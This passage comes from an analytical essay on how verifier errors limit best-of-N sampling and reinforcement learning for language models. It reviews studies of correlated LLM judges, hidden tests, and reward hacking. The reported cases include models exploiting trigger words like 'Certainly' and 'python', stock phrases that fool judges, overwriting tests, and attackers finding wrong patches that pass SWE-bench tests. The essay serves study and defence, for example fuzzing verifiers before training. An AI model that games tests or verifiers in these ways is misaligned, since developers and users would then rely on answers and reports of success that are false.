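Adding verifiers has a limited effect if some wrong answers pass all of them. Suppose 1% of wrong answers have a feature that makes every verifier accept them. The verifiers' combined likelihood ratio then cannot exceed 100, however many the satisficer adds. If 1% of candidate answers are right, at most about 50% of those that pass are right. If a directed search raises the share of wrong answers with that feature to 10%, the maximum falls to about 9%.

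Aksu gives a general form of this limit. If all the verifiers use the same evidence, their combined verdict cannot be more accurate than the best decision possible from that evidence. For example, ten judges that only read a program's code may all miss an error that running it would reveal.

Real judges are far from independent. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a finding that nine leading language models acting as judges carried only about two effective votes. Aksu's formula for the effective number of voters shows how much correlation this implies. With n voters and a correlation of γ between any two of them, it is

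n / (1 + (n − 1)γ),

which never exceeds 1/γ. Nine judges are worth two if γ is about 0.44, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above about 2.3.

Majority voting also can't eliminate errors by adding judges when the judges find the same cases difficult. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on 90% of cases but only 30% of the time on the other 10%, and their errors are otherwise independent. A single judge is wrong in 11.5% of cases. With an unlimited number of judges, the majority is still wrong in 10%, because it nearly always gets the difficult cases wrong. An exploit could create more of these difficult cases.

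Weighting the votes to allow for correlation may help a little. In the study of nine judges, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Gupta and Joshi also report a study in which a similar method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two known exploits. Neither study tested its method while a model was training against the judges.

The quality of individual verifiers also matters. In the figures Gupta and Joshi collected, one language model accepted 84% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones on a set of mathematics problems, a likelihood ratio of only 2.5. Another model accepted 61% of right answers on other problems but only 2% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 30. If a satisficer has the resources to keep searching, it can be reasonable to reject many right answers in order to accept few wrong ones.

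Whether an extra verifier protects the satisficer also depends on how the verifiers are combined. Some training methods check answers with a simple rule and consult a language model only when the rule rejects an answer. In one case this added 6% to the time for each training step. The second check recovers correct answers in unusual formats, but it can only increase the number of false acceptances, because an answer now passes if either verifier accepts it.

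### Hidden and random tests

The programmer who needs a date function can prevent programs from storing the expected answers by drawing new pairs of dates after she receives each program. In Lu's model of verification, the generator likewise commits to its answer before the checker receives random bits that the generator never sees.

Fresh tests reveal common errors more reliably than rare ones. A program that gives wrong answers for 10% of date pairs has about a 12% chance of passing 20 random tests. One that is wrong for 1% of pairs has an 82% chance, and the programmer would need about 300 tests to bring this below 5%.

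Allowing for a long search takes relatively few extra tests. Suppose the generator proposes up to 20 programs, each wrong for at least 10% of date pairs. With 57 random tests per program, the chance that any program passes all its tests is below 5%. For 1,000 programs, 94 tests per program keep that chance below 5%. The number of tests grows slowly because each additional test reduces a bad program's chance of passing by at least a tenth.

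The programmer can even reuse one hidden set of tests if she tells the generator only that a program was rejected. Every reply is the same until a program passes, so the replies reveal nothing about which tests she chose. The generator's whole sequence of proposals could therefore have been fixed in advance, and 94 tests are still enough for 1,000 programs. If each rejection instead reveals the failed test and its expected answer, the generator can store these in a program that passes the entire set after at most 94 rejections.

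Secrecy also deprives an honest generator of feedback it could learn from. Lu measured the benefit of such feedback in an experiment on small logic programs with eight inputs. The verifier tried all 256 combinations of inputs, so it could not accept an incorrect program. A search that received a failed case after each rejection needed about 10 verifier calls on average to find a correct program, while one that was told only that its program had failed needed 1,094. Both searches ended with the same programs.

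Feedback from a verifier that never makes false acceptances is harmless. But a program with 64 binary inputs has about 18 billion billion input combinations, far too many to test. A programmer with an incomplete test suite could reveal one set of tests to guide the search and keep another hidden for the final decision. The generator may then overfit the visible tests, but it gains no direct information about the hidden ones.

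The hidden tests also need correct answers. A trusted calendar library can supply them for dates, but new essays may need new human ratings. When an AI agent proposes modified versions of itself, Lu recommends comparing each new version with the current one on fresh evaluations, and adding a separately justified allowance for differences between the evaluations and actual use.

### Guarding against the worst plausible true value

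When nobody can check enough options directly, a designer may still know roughly how well the estimate tracks true value on ordinary cases. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the correlation r between a proxy reward and the true reward is known for the situations a reference policy encounters. Like Gillen, they choose the policy with the best worst case, here across every true reward function consistent with that correlation.

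Let P be the policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference average. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which grows as the new policy favours things that the reference policy rarely does. The theorem guarantees that the improvement in true reward over the reference policy, also in standard deviations, is at least

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

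The same formula applies to a blind satisficer that draws from the reference distribution. If it accepts the top fraction p, then χ² = 1/p − 1. The results for normally distributed estimates are as follows.

| Accepted fraction | Guaranteed improvement if r = 0.9 | Lowest r that rules out a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | −1.78 | 0.96 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the designer can safely accept the top 10% but cannot be sure that the top 1% is better than a random draw. The last column is a form of robust satisficing. Someone who only wants to avoid a loss, and is unsure of the correlation, would choose the top half because it stays acceptable over the widest range of values.

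The formula also serves as a warning in the earlier example, where one option in 1,000 was bad but had a high estimate, and the correlation was 0.95. It guarantees an improvement of about 0.5 at a threshold of 2 but does not guarantee any improvement at a threshold of 3, where accepted options were worse than a random draw.

Liu and colleagues trained policies in five simulated environments. Their methods achieved better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy but does not optimise for the worst case. Optimising for the worst possible true reward makes a policy more cautious, so it may give up gains available under the actual reward. The approach also requires an accurate estimate of how much more often the new policy reaches each situation than the reference policy does.

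The guarantee covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes produces. If the new policy does something the reference policy never does, the correlation places no limit on how bad the result could be, however high it was on ordinary cases. This includes any new kind of exploit that the search finds.

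## Does repeated sampling raise false acceptances when nothing targets the evaluator?

The simplest kind of search draws options from a fixed distribution until one passes, without adjusting to rejections. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) argues for using language models this way. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, one model solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. At the time, the best system limited to one attempt solved 43%. These figures count an issue as solved if any attempt passes the project's tests, so they depend on how often the tests pass a wrong solution.

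Whether extra attempts make false acceptances more common depends on whether one looks at a single task or at many.

### On a single task, the number of tries makes no difference

Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability r on each try. The verifier accepts a correct program with probability c and rejects a wrong one with probability s. A try then ends in one of three ways:

- a correct program passes, with probability rc;
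- a wrong program passes, with probability (1 − r)(1 − s);
- the program fails, with the remaining probability, b.

The *precision* is the chance that the first program to pass is correct. As in the earlier illustration with honest passes and exploits, it is the rate of correct passes divided by the rate of all passes:

precision = rc / (rc + (1 − r)(1 − s)).

If the tries are independent, precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, does not depend on the number of tries. A program that passes on the fiftieth try is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first, so more tries cannot make up for a poor verifier.

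If the satisficer gives up after N tries, its chance of ending with a correct program is the precision multiplied by 1 − bᴺ, the chance that anything passes. Iyengar (2026) proves this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for someone who draws all N programs and then picks a passing one at random. The proof treats the programs as arriving in random order, so picking a passing program at random is the same as taking the first one that passes. A satisficer that stops at the first pass therefore does equally well with fewer tries. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping early saved 5–25% of the budget.

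False rejections only slow the search if the verifier never passes a wrong program, but otherwise they also lower precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. Suppose half of the programs are correct and 2% of the wrong ones pass. Precision is 98% if every correct program passes, 83% if one in ten does, and zero if none does. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems rejected some solutions listed as correct. Some of these tests accepted only one particular output where the problem allowed several.

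### Across many tasks, later passes are less reliable

The share of accepted programs that are correct (precision) depends on the share of sampled programs that are correct (r), which is lower on harder tasks. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct program and 2% of wrong ones. On an easy task with r = 0.5, precision is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 98%. On a hard task with r = 0.01, it is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0198), or about 34%. The verifier's error rates are the same on both tasks, but the hard one has 99 wrong programs for every correct one.

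If half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, the results change with the number of tries as follows.

| Tries allowed per task | Tasks with a correct accepted program | Tasks with a wrong accepted program | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 65% | 33% | 33% |

Nearly every easy task has a passing program within ten tries, so later tries go almost entirely to hard tasks. A program that first passes on the eleventh try is wrong 65% of the time. Going from 10 tries to 100 adds about two wrong programs for every correct one.

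The share of accepted programs that are wrong stops rising at 34%, however long the search continues. It rises because extra tries add tasks that a shorter search would have left unanswered, and whose accepted programs are unreliable regardless of search length. Extra tries do not make the accepted programs for any given task worse.

### Evidence from programs and mathematics

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) drew attention to this problem using two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, which have a limited set of tests for each task. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the extended tests. Models wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+. One weak model wrote 1,000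 per task for HumanEval+ because its programs so rarely passed.

For each model, Stroebl and colleagues calculated the accuracy it would reach with unlimited tries, which is the precision averaged over tasks. Weaker models had lower ceilings. For many of them, the ceiling was below the accuracy GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, achieved with one program per task, so resampling could not close the gap. The ceiling is less certain for the weakest model, which had no passing program on many tasks even after 1,000 tries.

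Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also rounded them down to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The error is systematic because any program with the same mistake would pass, but the model had not used the test results to find this flaw in the tests.

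Stroebl and colleagues then considered penalties for wrong programs. An accepted program earned 1 point if it was correct and lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points if it was wrong. A task with no passing program earned nothing. They calculated the average reward for every limit up to 200 tries, shuffling the order of the programs 1,000 times. The best limit was often below 10, even though there was no penalty for extra tries. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the tasks at all.

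The reason is the mix of easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of HumanEval tasks were easy, with an average success rate of 87% per try, and the rest were hard, with an average of 13%. The original tests passed about a quarter of its wrong programs. By the precision formula, an accepted program is correct about 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% on a hard one. The pattern was weaker for some other models, including Code Llama. Their share of wrong programs rose slowly with the number of tries, so the best limit on tries was much higher when wrong programs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference. They also did not check whether the models' training data included these tasks, which could have led some models to fit the original tests.

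In Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Mining or Synthesis?*, human experts checked solutions to mathematics problems that had passed an automatic verifier. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that judged solutions in the same way rejected only 24% and 13% for five to eight attempts. A developer who relied on either model would have seen the upward trend but underestimated the rejection rate for five to eight attempts by half or more.

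In Rao and colleagues' mathematical model, every wrong solution has the same chance of passing the verifier and nothing guides the search. Their description of large-scale sampling as an adversary that mines the verifier for errors is therefore too strong for this model, where the number of attempts matters only because it indicates how hard the problem is. They also show that the share of newly answered problems with false answers approaches 100% as attempts increase, but this requires some problems to have a success rate near zero. If the lowest success rate were 1%, as in the example with easy and hard tasks, the share would level off at about 66%.

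Large differences in difficulty seem to be common. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of problems per try, on average, in a sample of 128 from MATH, a collection of competition problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

### Error rates depend on the generator

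In the precision formula, s depends on the generator as well as the verifier. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed the original HumanEval tests for 17 models. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and it correlated strongly with the models' accuracy. Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes, which a short list of tests is more likely to miss.

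This is compatible with the finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because the two studies use the term differently. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose that on some task the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. If 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs pass and 31% of the strong model's do, then the share of accepted programs that are correct is 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model's wrong programs pass about twenty times as often, but it produces so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

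A developer who replaces the generator therefore has to measure the evaluator's errors again. If the evaluator gives scores, adjusting the threshold may be enough. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model under 19 reward models (models trained to score answers). At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When he set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9. A set of tests that only passes or fails programs has no threshold to adjust.

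### Checking the same answer again

A satisficer can also spend its budget on more checks of each answer. Lu distinguishes this from drawing new answers, which is a search policy and isn't supported by the theorem that repeated independent checks reduce error. But repeated checks are rarely independent, because a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once is likely to accept it again, and other judges are likely to accept it too.

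Iyengar represents this by giving each answer its own probability of passing a check. Suppose 60% of wrong answers pass 75% of checks, and the other 40% pass only 5%. A single check then accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over very many checks accepts 60%, because it accepts the wrong answers that pass most checks and rejects the rest. If 90% of correct answers always pass and the other 10% never do, extra checks don't change the 90% acceptance rate for correct answers. If 40% of all answers are correct, the majority vote lowers precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, from 56% to 50%.

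Extra checks lower precision exactly when they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges, treating each check as a call to a randomly chosen judge.

- On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, going from one check to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The share of problems answered correctly changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. A third of the wrong answers had fooled at least six of the eight judges.
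- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine checks reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%. With 64 candidate answers per question, the share answered correctly rose by 4.8 points.

A forecast based on the judges' average error rates predicted a gain of 10 points on GPQA, about twice the actual gain. The forecast was too high because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question. Iyengar predicted the gain to within 0.2 points by using the judges' verdicts on individual answers from a sample of other questions. Averages over tasks can mislead here, as they do for the precision of programs.

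### Random errors can ruin selection

All these errors were at least partly systematic, but Hou's *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested random ones. A small language model with about a billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Hou chose one answer per question using verifiers of different quality. To make the noisy verifiers, Hou flipped a fixed proportion of the correct verdicts, whatever the answers contained. Another verifier checked only whether the answer was in the required format.

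| Verifier | Questions answered correctly with 32 answers to choose from |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| Format only | 21.3% |

A single answer was correct 20.9% of the time. Choosing the most common answer, which needs no verifier, raised this to 45.5%, far better than using the verifier with 30% of its verdicts flipped.

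Hou attributes the losses to picking the top of a ranking, where the candidates are closest together. When the verdict is pass or fail, the precision formula gives a simpler explanation. On average, about 6.7 of the 32 answers are correct and 25.3 are wrong. If 10% of verdicts are flipped, about 6.0 correct and 2.5 wrong answers pass, so about 70% of the passing answers are correct. The measured result was lower mainly because many questions were harder than average. If only one of a question's 32 answers were correct, an average of 0.9 correct and 3.1 wrong answers would pass.

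The format check failed for a different reason. In a separate test, about 94% of the model's answers had the right format, so a check of format alone excluded very few, and choosing among the rest was almost the same as choosing at random. Under blind sampling, a systematic error of this kind makes selection nearly useless but does not make the result worse than a single draw.

Flipped verdicts did much less harm when Hou used the same verifiers as rewards to train the model. Training with a perfect verifier raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of that gain, whereas selection kept 57% of its own. Training compares each answer with others to the same question and averages over many comparisons. If a share ε of verdicts is flipped, a correct answer earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε, so correct answers still do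 better as long as ε is below one half. Selection acts on individual verdicts, so it doesn't average out the flips.

With the format-only reward, the two runs achieved 30% and 16% of the possible gain, although 97% of the answers ended up in the right format. The comparison covers only one small model, and Hou trained it with the perfect verifier only once. But it suggests that whether an error is random matters much more in training than in blind selection, where the rates at which right and wrong answers pass determine the precision on each task.

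### When to stop trying

Simon's house seller lowers his aspiration level when acceptable offers are hard to find. That is sensible because he knows what each offer is worth. If the evaluator makes errors, a long run of rejections is also evidence that the task is hard, and on a hard task a passing option is less likely to be good. It may be better to give up than to lower the threshold, which would admit more bad options just when they are most common.

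How soon depends on the cost of a false acceptance. If a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one costs C, another try is worthwhile only if

rc > C × (1 − r)(1 − s),

which means that the precision must exceed C/(1 + C). At C = 4, it must exceed 80%. The satisficer does not know whether a given task is easy or hard, but it can infer this from the rejections so far. In the example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the best limit is six tries at C = 1 and three at C = 4.

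The right threshold also depends on how many attempts are available. Iyengar examined solutions that an AI agent had proposed for real software issues and a language model had scored. With one attempt per issue, requiring a score of at least 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected correct solutions and there was no other attempt to use instead. The planning method he proposes used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. His measure treats submitting nothing as no worse than submitting a wrong solution. A heavier penalty for wrong solutions would favour a stricter threshold even with one attempt.

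Blind sampling therefore supports the claim that a threshold limits the harm, because the generator does not change and the quantilizer bound still applies. How tight that limit is depends on the task. In the example, the threshold makes no program more than about twice as likely on an easy task, but on a hard task, where only 3% of programs pass, it can make a program up to 34 times as likely. A cap on the number of tries protects the satisficer mainly by leaving such hard tasks unanswered.

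None of the generators in these sampling experiments used the verifier's verdicts to choose its next proposal. If directing the search this way raised the pass rate of wrong programs from 2% to 20% in the example, and the model wrote correct programs no more often than before, precision would fall from 98% to 83% on easy tasks and from 34% to about 5% on hard ones.

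## Do training and search find the errors that can be exploited?

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning with an accept-or-reject reward, they use a verifier's verdicts to direct a search. The model writes several answers to each question, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on the *advantage*, which is an answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers passes, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others each have an advantage of about −0.6. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

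In this kind of training, a wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a right one. Experiments can show whether training finds such answers, and whether their rarity at the start makes this less likely.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues used sums of three to six decimal numbers because a program can check every answer exactly, so they could train a model on deliberately faulty verdicts and still measure its true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions at every step. They introduced one kind of error at a time, then tested the trained models on 500 new questions.

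| Error in the verifier | Qwen: answers correct | OLMo: answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
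| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen got 20.6% right and OLMo 16.2%.

Random errors mostly slowed training without changing its direction because, as in Hou's training runs, right answers still earned more than wrong ones on average. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues in which, with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, one model still reached 72% on a set of mathematics problems, against 76% without noise. But random errors are not always so mild, and another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% were reversed.

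Systematic false rejections also caused a delay, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to make the language detector misclassify its answers.

Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. Accuracy reached a *plateau* with the verifier that passes near misses. By about step 50 almost every answer passed, which left the models with little to learn from. The word "Certainly" also led to a plateau, but "python" led to a *collapse*, in which training destroyed most of the models' initial ability.

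For a satisficer, the difference between a plateau and a collapse is large. If someone later obtained a perfect verifier and drew up to 16 answers per question, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" error would find a right answer to 90% of the questions, about the same as the model trained without errors (91%). The model trained with the "python" error would find one for only 4%, compared with 86% for the untrained model. OLMo recovered less from the "Certainly" error, reaching 83% compared with 96%.

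### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Both models changed their answers beyond adding the trigger word. The model whose trigger word was "Certainly" began with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. The model whose trigger word was "python" wrote something resembling a Python program and put an arbitrary number where the program's output would go. One such answer gave −33.054 for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637.

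Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t. They calculate each answer's advantage A* from the true verdicts instead of the faulty ones, then average it over the set S of answers that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1/|S|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S.

Suppose two of four answers are right. The right answers then have a true advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. C is 1 if the trigger appears only in the two right answers, 0 if it appears in one right answer and one wrong answer, and −1 if it appears only in the two wrong answers.

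A trigger with a positive conditional advantage belongs to a way of answering that tends to work, so the model gets better at the task as the trigger spreads, until nearly every answer passes and progress stops. If the conditional advantage is negative, the trigger belongs to a way of answering that tends to fail, and rewarding the trigger displaces the better way of answering.

### When a low starting rate helps

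To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 separate times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase. The phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before this training. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
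| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one caused a collapse, in which the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. The other became even rarer as the model learned to add correctly, so the error stopped mattering. Rarity gave little protection against phrases that accompany right answers. "Add the first" spread along with the correct method, and accuracy ended up nearly as low as it did with the phrase that had been more than twice as common. Each phrase had only one training run, so the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern.

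Even the rarer phrases appeared in about one answer in 20, but much rarer triggers may never appear. A run of 500 steps produces 128,000 answers. A trigger with a probability of one in 1,000 would appear about 128 times even if training never made it more common, and it would earn a reward each time. A trigger with a probability of one in a million would have a 12% chance of appearing. When Egashira and colleagues used the "python" error with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python" during training, and its accuracy rose much as it did with correct verdicts.

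That model was more vulnerable to the verifier that passes near misses. Training collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. The model could probably produce near misses from the start, so rewarding them did not train it to do better. Testing the verifier on one model's answers may therefore miss an error that another model will exploit.

An exploit that works only some of the time is also less dangerous. When the verifier passed wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed considerably but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error, probably because the exploit earns less reward than trying to solve the sums once a model gets more than half of them right.

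A verifier with a lower starting rate of accepted errors can even lead to lower accuracy after training. Suppose a verifier accepts answers within 10% of the correct one. For the sum that equals 79.637, it accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. If it accepted only the errors above, from 79.6 to 87.6, it would pass fewer wrong answers from the untrained model. But when Egashira and colleagues made the range one-sided in this way, accuracy after training was lower, especially for OLMo. A model gets a wide margin on both sides of its guess by aiming for the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer in the two-sided case but about 5% too high in the one-sided case.

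### Occasional checks against the truth

Developers who cannot use a perfect verifier on every answer may be able to use one on some of them. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verdicts with true ones at regular intervals. Using true verdicts in one step out of ten, or 12,800 of the 128,000 verdicts in a full run, made a plateau more like a delay. Preventing the collapse took true verdicts in every second step, or 64,000.

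In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then passed everything, so the models learned only from the steps with true verdicts. This works for training, but it causes a problem if someone later uses the faulty verifier as an acceptance test. The verifier passes every answer from such a model, so a satisficer who relies on it takes the model's first answer.

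The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters, but they come from one arithmetic task and errors the researchers added on purpose.

### Verifiers that developers actually use

Gupta and Joshi's survey covers training runs with errors that nobody planted. Some of the clearest exploits that models have found are in language models that act as judges. Zhao and colleagues gave four judges responses that consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, and the judges' average acceptance rates ranged from 6% to 81%. When the researchers trained a model against a susceptible judge, 94% of its outputs turned into one of these phrases.

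Such a weakness does not always cause a collapse. Li, Wu and Liu trained a model against an accept-or-reject judge ten times on mathematics problems, and five of the runs collapsed. Most of the outputs the judge wrongly accepted were empty. In another study in the survey, researchers built eight biases into judges. Models learned to exploit six of them during training, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

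Checkers that follow fixed rules can also fail if they test only part of what matters. Helff and colleagues asked models to find general rules in logic puzzles, but their checker tested only whether the models labelled the examples correctly. From about step 250, the reward diverged from true performance because the models listed the labels instead of finding the rule.

Khalifa and colleagues studied tasks in which a model could overwrite the tests. Two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained six models on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those examples contained this kind of cheating. Despite this low rate, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of outputs. The other four models cheated little or not at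 all.

Wu and Tang found that models return to an exploit most readily when honest rewards are scarce. As in the earlier illustration with two ways to pass, exploits make up a larger share of passes when honest passes are rare.

Developers can also train the judge to resist known exploits. Li, Wu and Liu did this with phrases they had found by searching. The average number of false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses across two datasets recurred. But when they searched the improved judges again, they found new phrases that passed between 9% and 31% of the time.

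The evidence is narrow in some respects. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and several important results depend on a single run or a single pairing of model and judge.

### Weak tests that did little harm

Natural errors do not always spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, the collection used in the resampling experiments. Zhang rewarded one group of runs for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same. Zhang fixed the main comparison and the criterion for success before collecting the data.

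After 400 steps, the runs with the original tests had a training reward 8.37 percentage points higher than the runs with more tests. On tasks that neither group had trained on, the runs with more tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The weak tests had inflated the training reward without noticeably affecting the models' ability.

False acceptances did not become more common either. Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that failed the extra ones was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained two other models for 800 steps and again found no increase, although for one of them a moderate rise could easily have gone undetected. A satisficer who accepted the first program to pass the original tests would have run about the same risk after training as before.

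The extra tests overstate that risk because they contain mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 of the first model's programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged that 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, inputs that the task did not allow, or disputes about conventions.

The way training calculates rewards helps explain the result. A right program and a wrong one earn the same reward if both pass, so training does not favour the wrong one. Training pushes the model towards errors only when every passing program in a group is wrong. In the first model, this happened in about 12% of the groups where any program passed.

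Whether training finds an error probably also depends on how many questions the error affects. The word "python" made the verifier accept an answer to any sum, so learning to use it on one question helped a model on all the others. A gap in the tests for one programming task usually helps only with that task. In the largest recurring group of false acceptances, all 55 wrong programs were different, which suggests that the model had not settled on one trick. Zhang also found most of the same wrong outputs in samples from the untrained models.

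Storing the expected answers, as in the earlier date function example, would have worked on many tasks at once. Zhang looked for such signs of deliberate cheating and found none. But the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find methods that these did not. The evidence shows only that one set of weak tests did limited harm over a few hundred steps, and Zhang claims no more than that.

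### When someone searches for wrong answers on purpose

A model that learns only from rewards may overlook errors that an attacker would find. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used language models to search for incorrect patches (program changes) that would pass the tests for 49 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from an early version of this audit, in which an iterative search succeeded on 28.5% of tasks and a single attempt on 18.4%.

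Rajan later compared each passing patch with the project's own fix. On three tasks, every passing patch was correct, so the original attacker's rate fell from 28.6% to 22.4%. On each of the other 11 tasks with a passing patch, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the project's fix on some input, though some of these patches may still be acceptable solutions. The rate is 8.2% if only differences on inputs mentioned in the issue count.

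With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average rate over three runs was 57.8%. Each run succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks, but at least one run succeeded on 35 of them (71%), so a single search can miss many of the tasks where the tests are weak. This attacker saw part of the correct fix, which a model in training would not see. When the attacker saw none of the fix, the average rate fell to 32.0%.

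Wrong patches are much less common when nobody asks for them. Rajan examined 873 patches that developers had used to train a coding model because they passed the tests. The text of every patch differed from the official fix. A language model that reviewed the evidence judged 6.9% of them wrong. The figures for two other training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%. These are percentages of patches, while the attack rates are percentages of tasks, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that tests can be easy to defeat even when ordinary training data does not contain many cases where a model has defeated them.

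Repairing the tests only partly helps. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, another set of software problems, spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then tried a few attacks on 100 of the remaining tasks and found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of them. Tests for scientific tasks were harder to exploit. An AI agent with up to an hour per task failed to cheat on any of the 61 tasks.

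Developers can use a language model to try to write better tests, but in Rajan's experiment, 62% of these tests rejected the correct fix. Developers can remove such tests by running each new test on the official fix. They also have to run it on the wrong patch, because a test that accepts the official fix may accept the wrong patch too.

### Looking for errors before training starts

*Fuzzing* is a standard way to find software bugs by generating many awkward inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to verifiers so that developers can find false acceptances before a model does.

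1. He starts with simple tasks that have known answers, in arithmetic, structured requests to software tools, and short programs.
2. He generates faulty answers of many kinds, such as an arithmetic response that mentions the correct number but ends with a different one.
3. He runs each answer through the verifier under test and through a stricter version.
4. Any answer that passes the first verifier but fails the stricter one points to a possible bug. He adds a check for it and repeats the process with new inputs.

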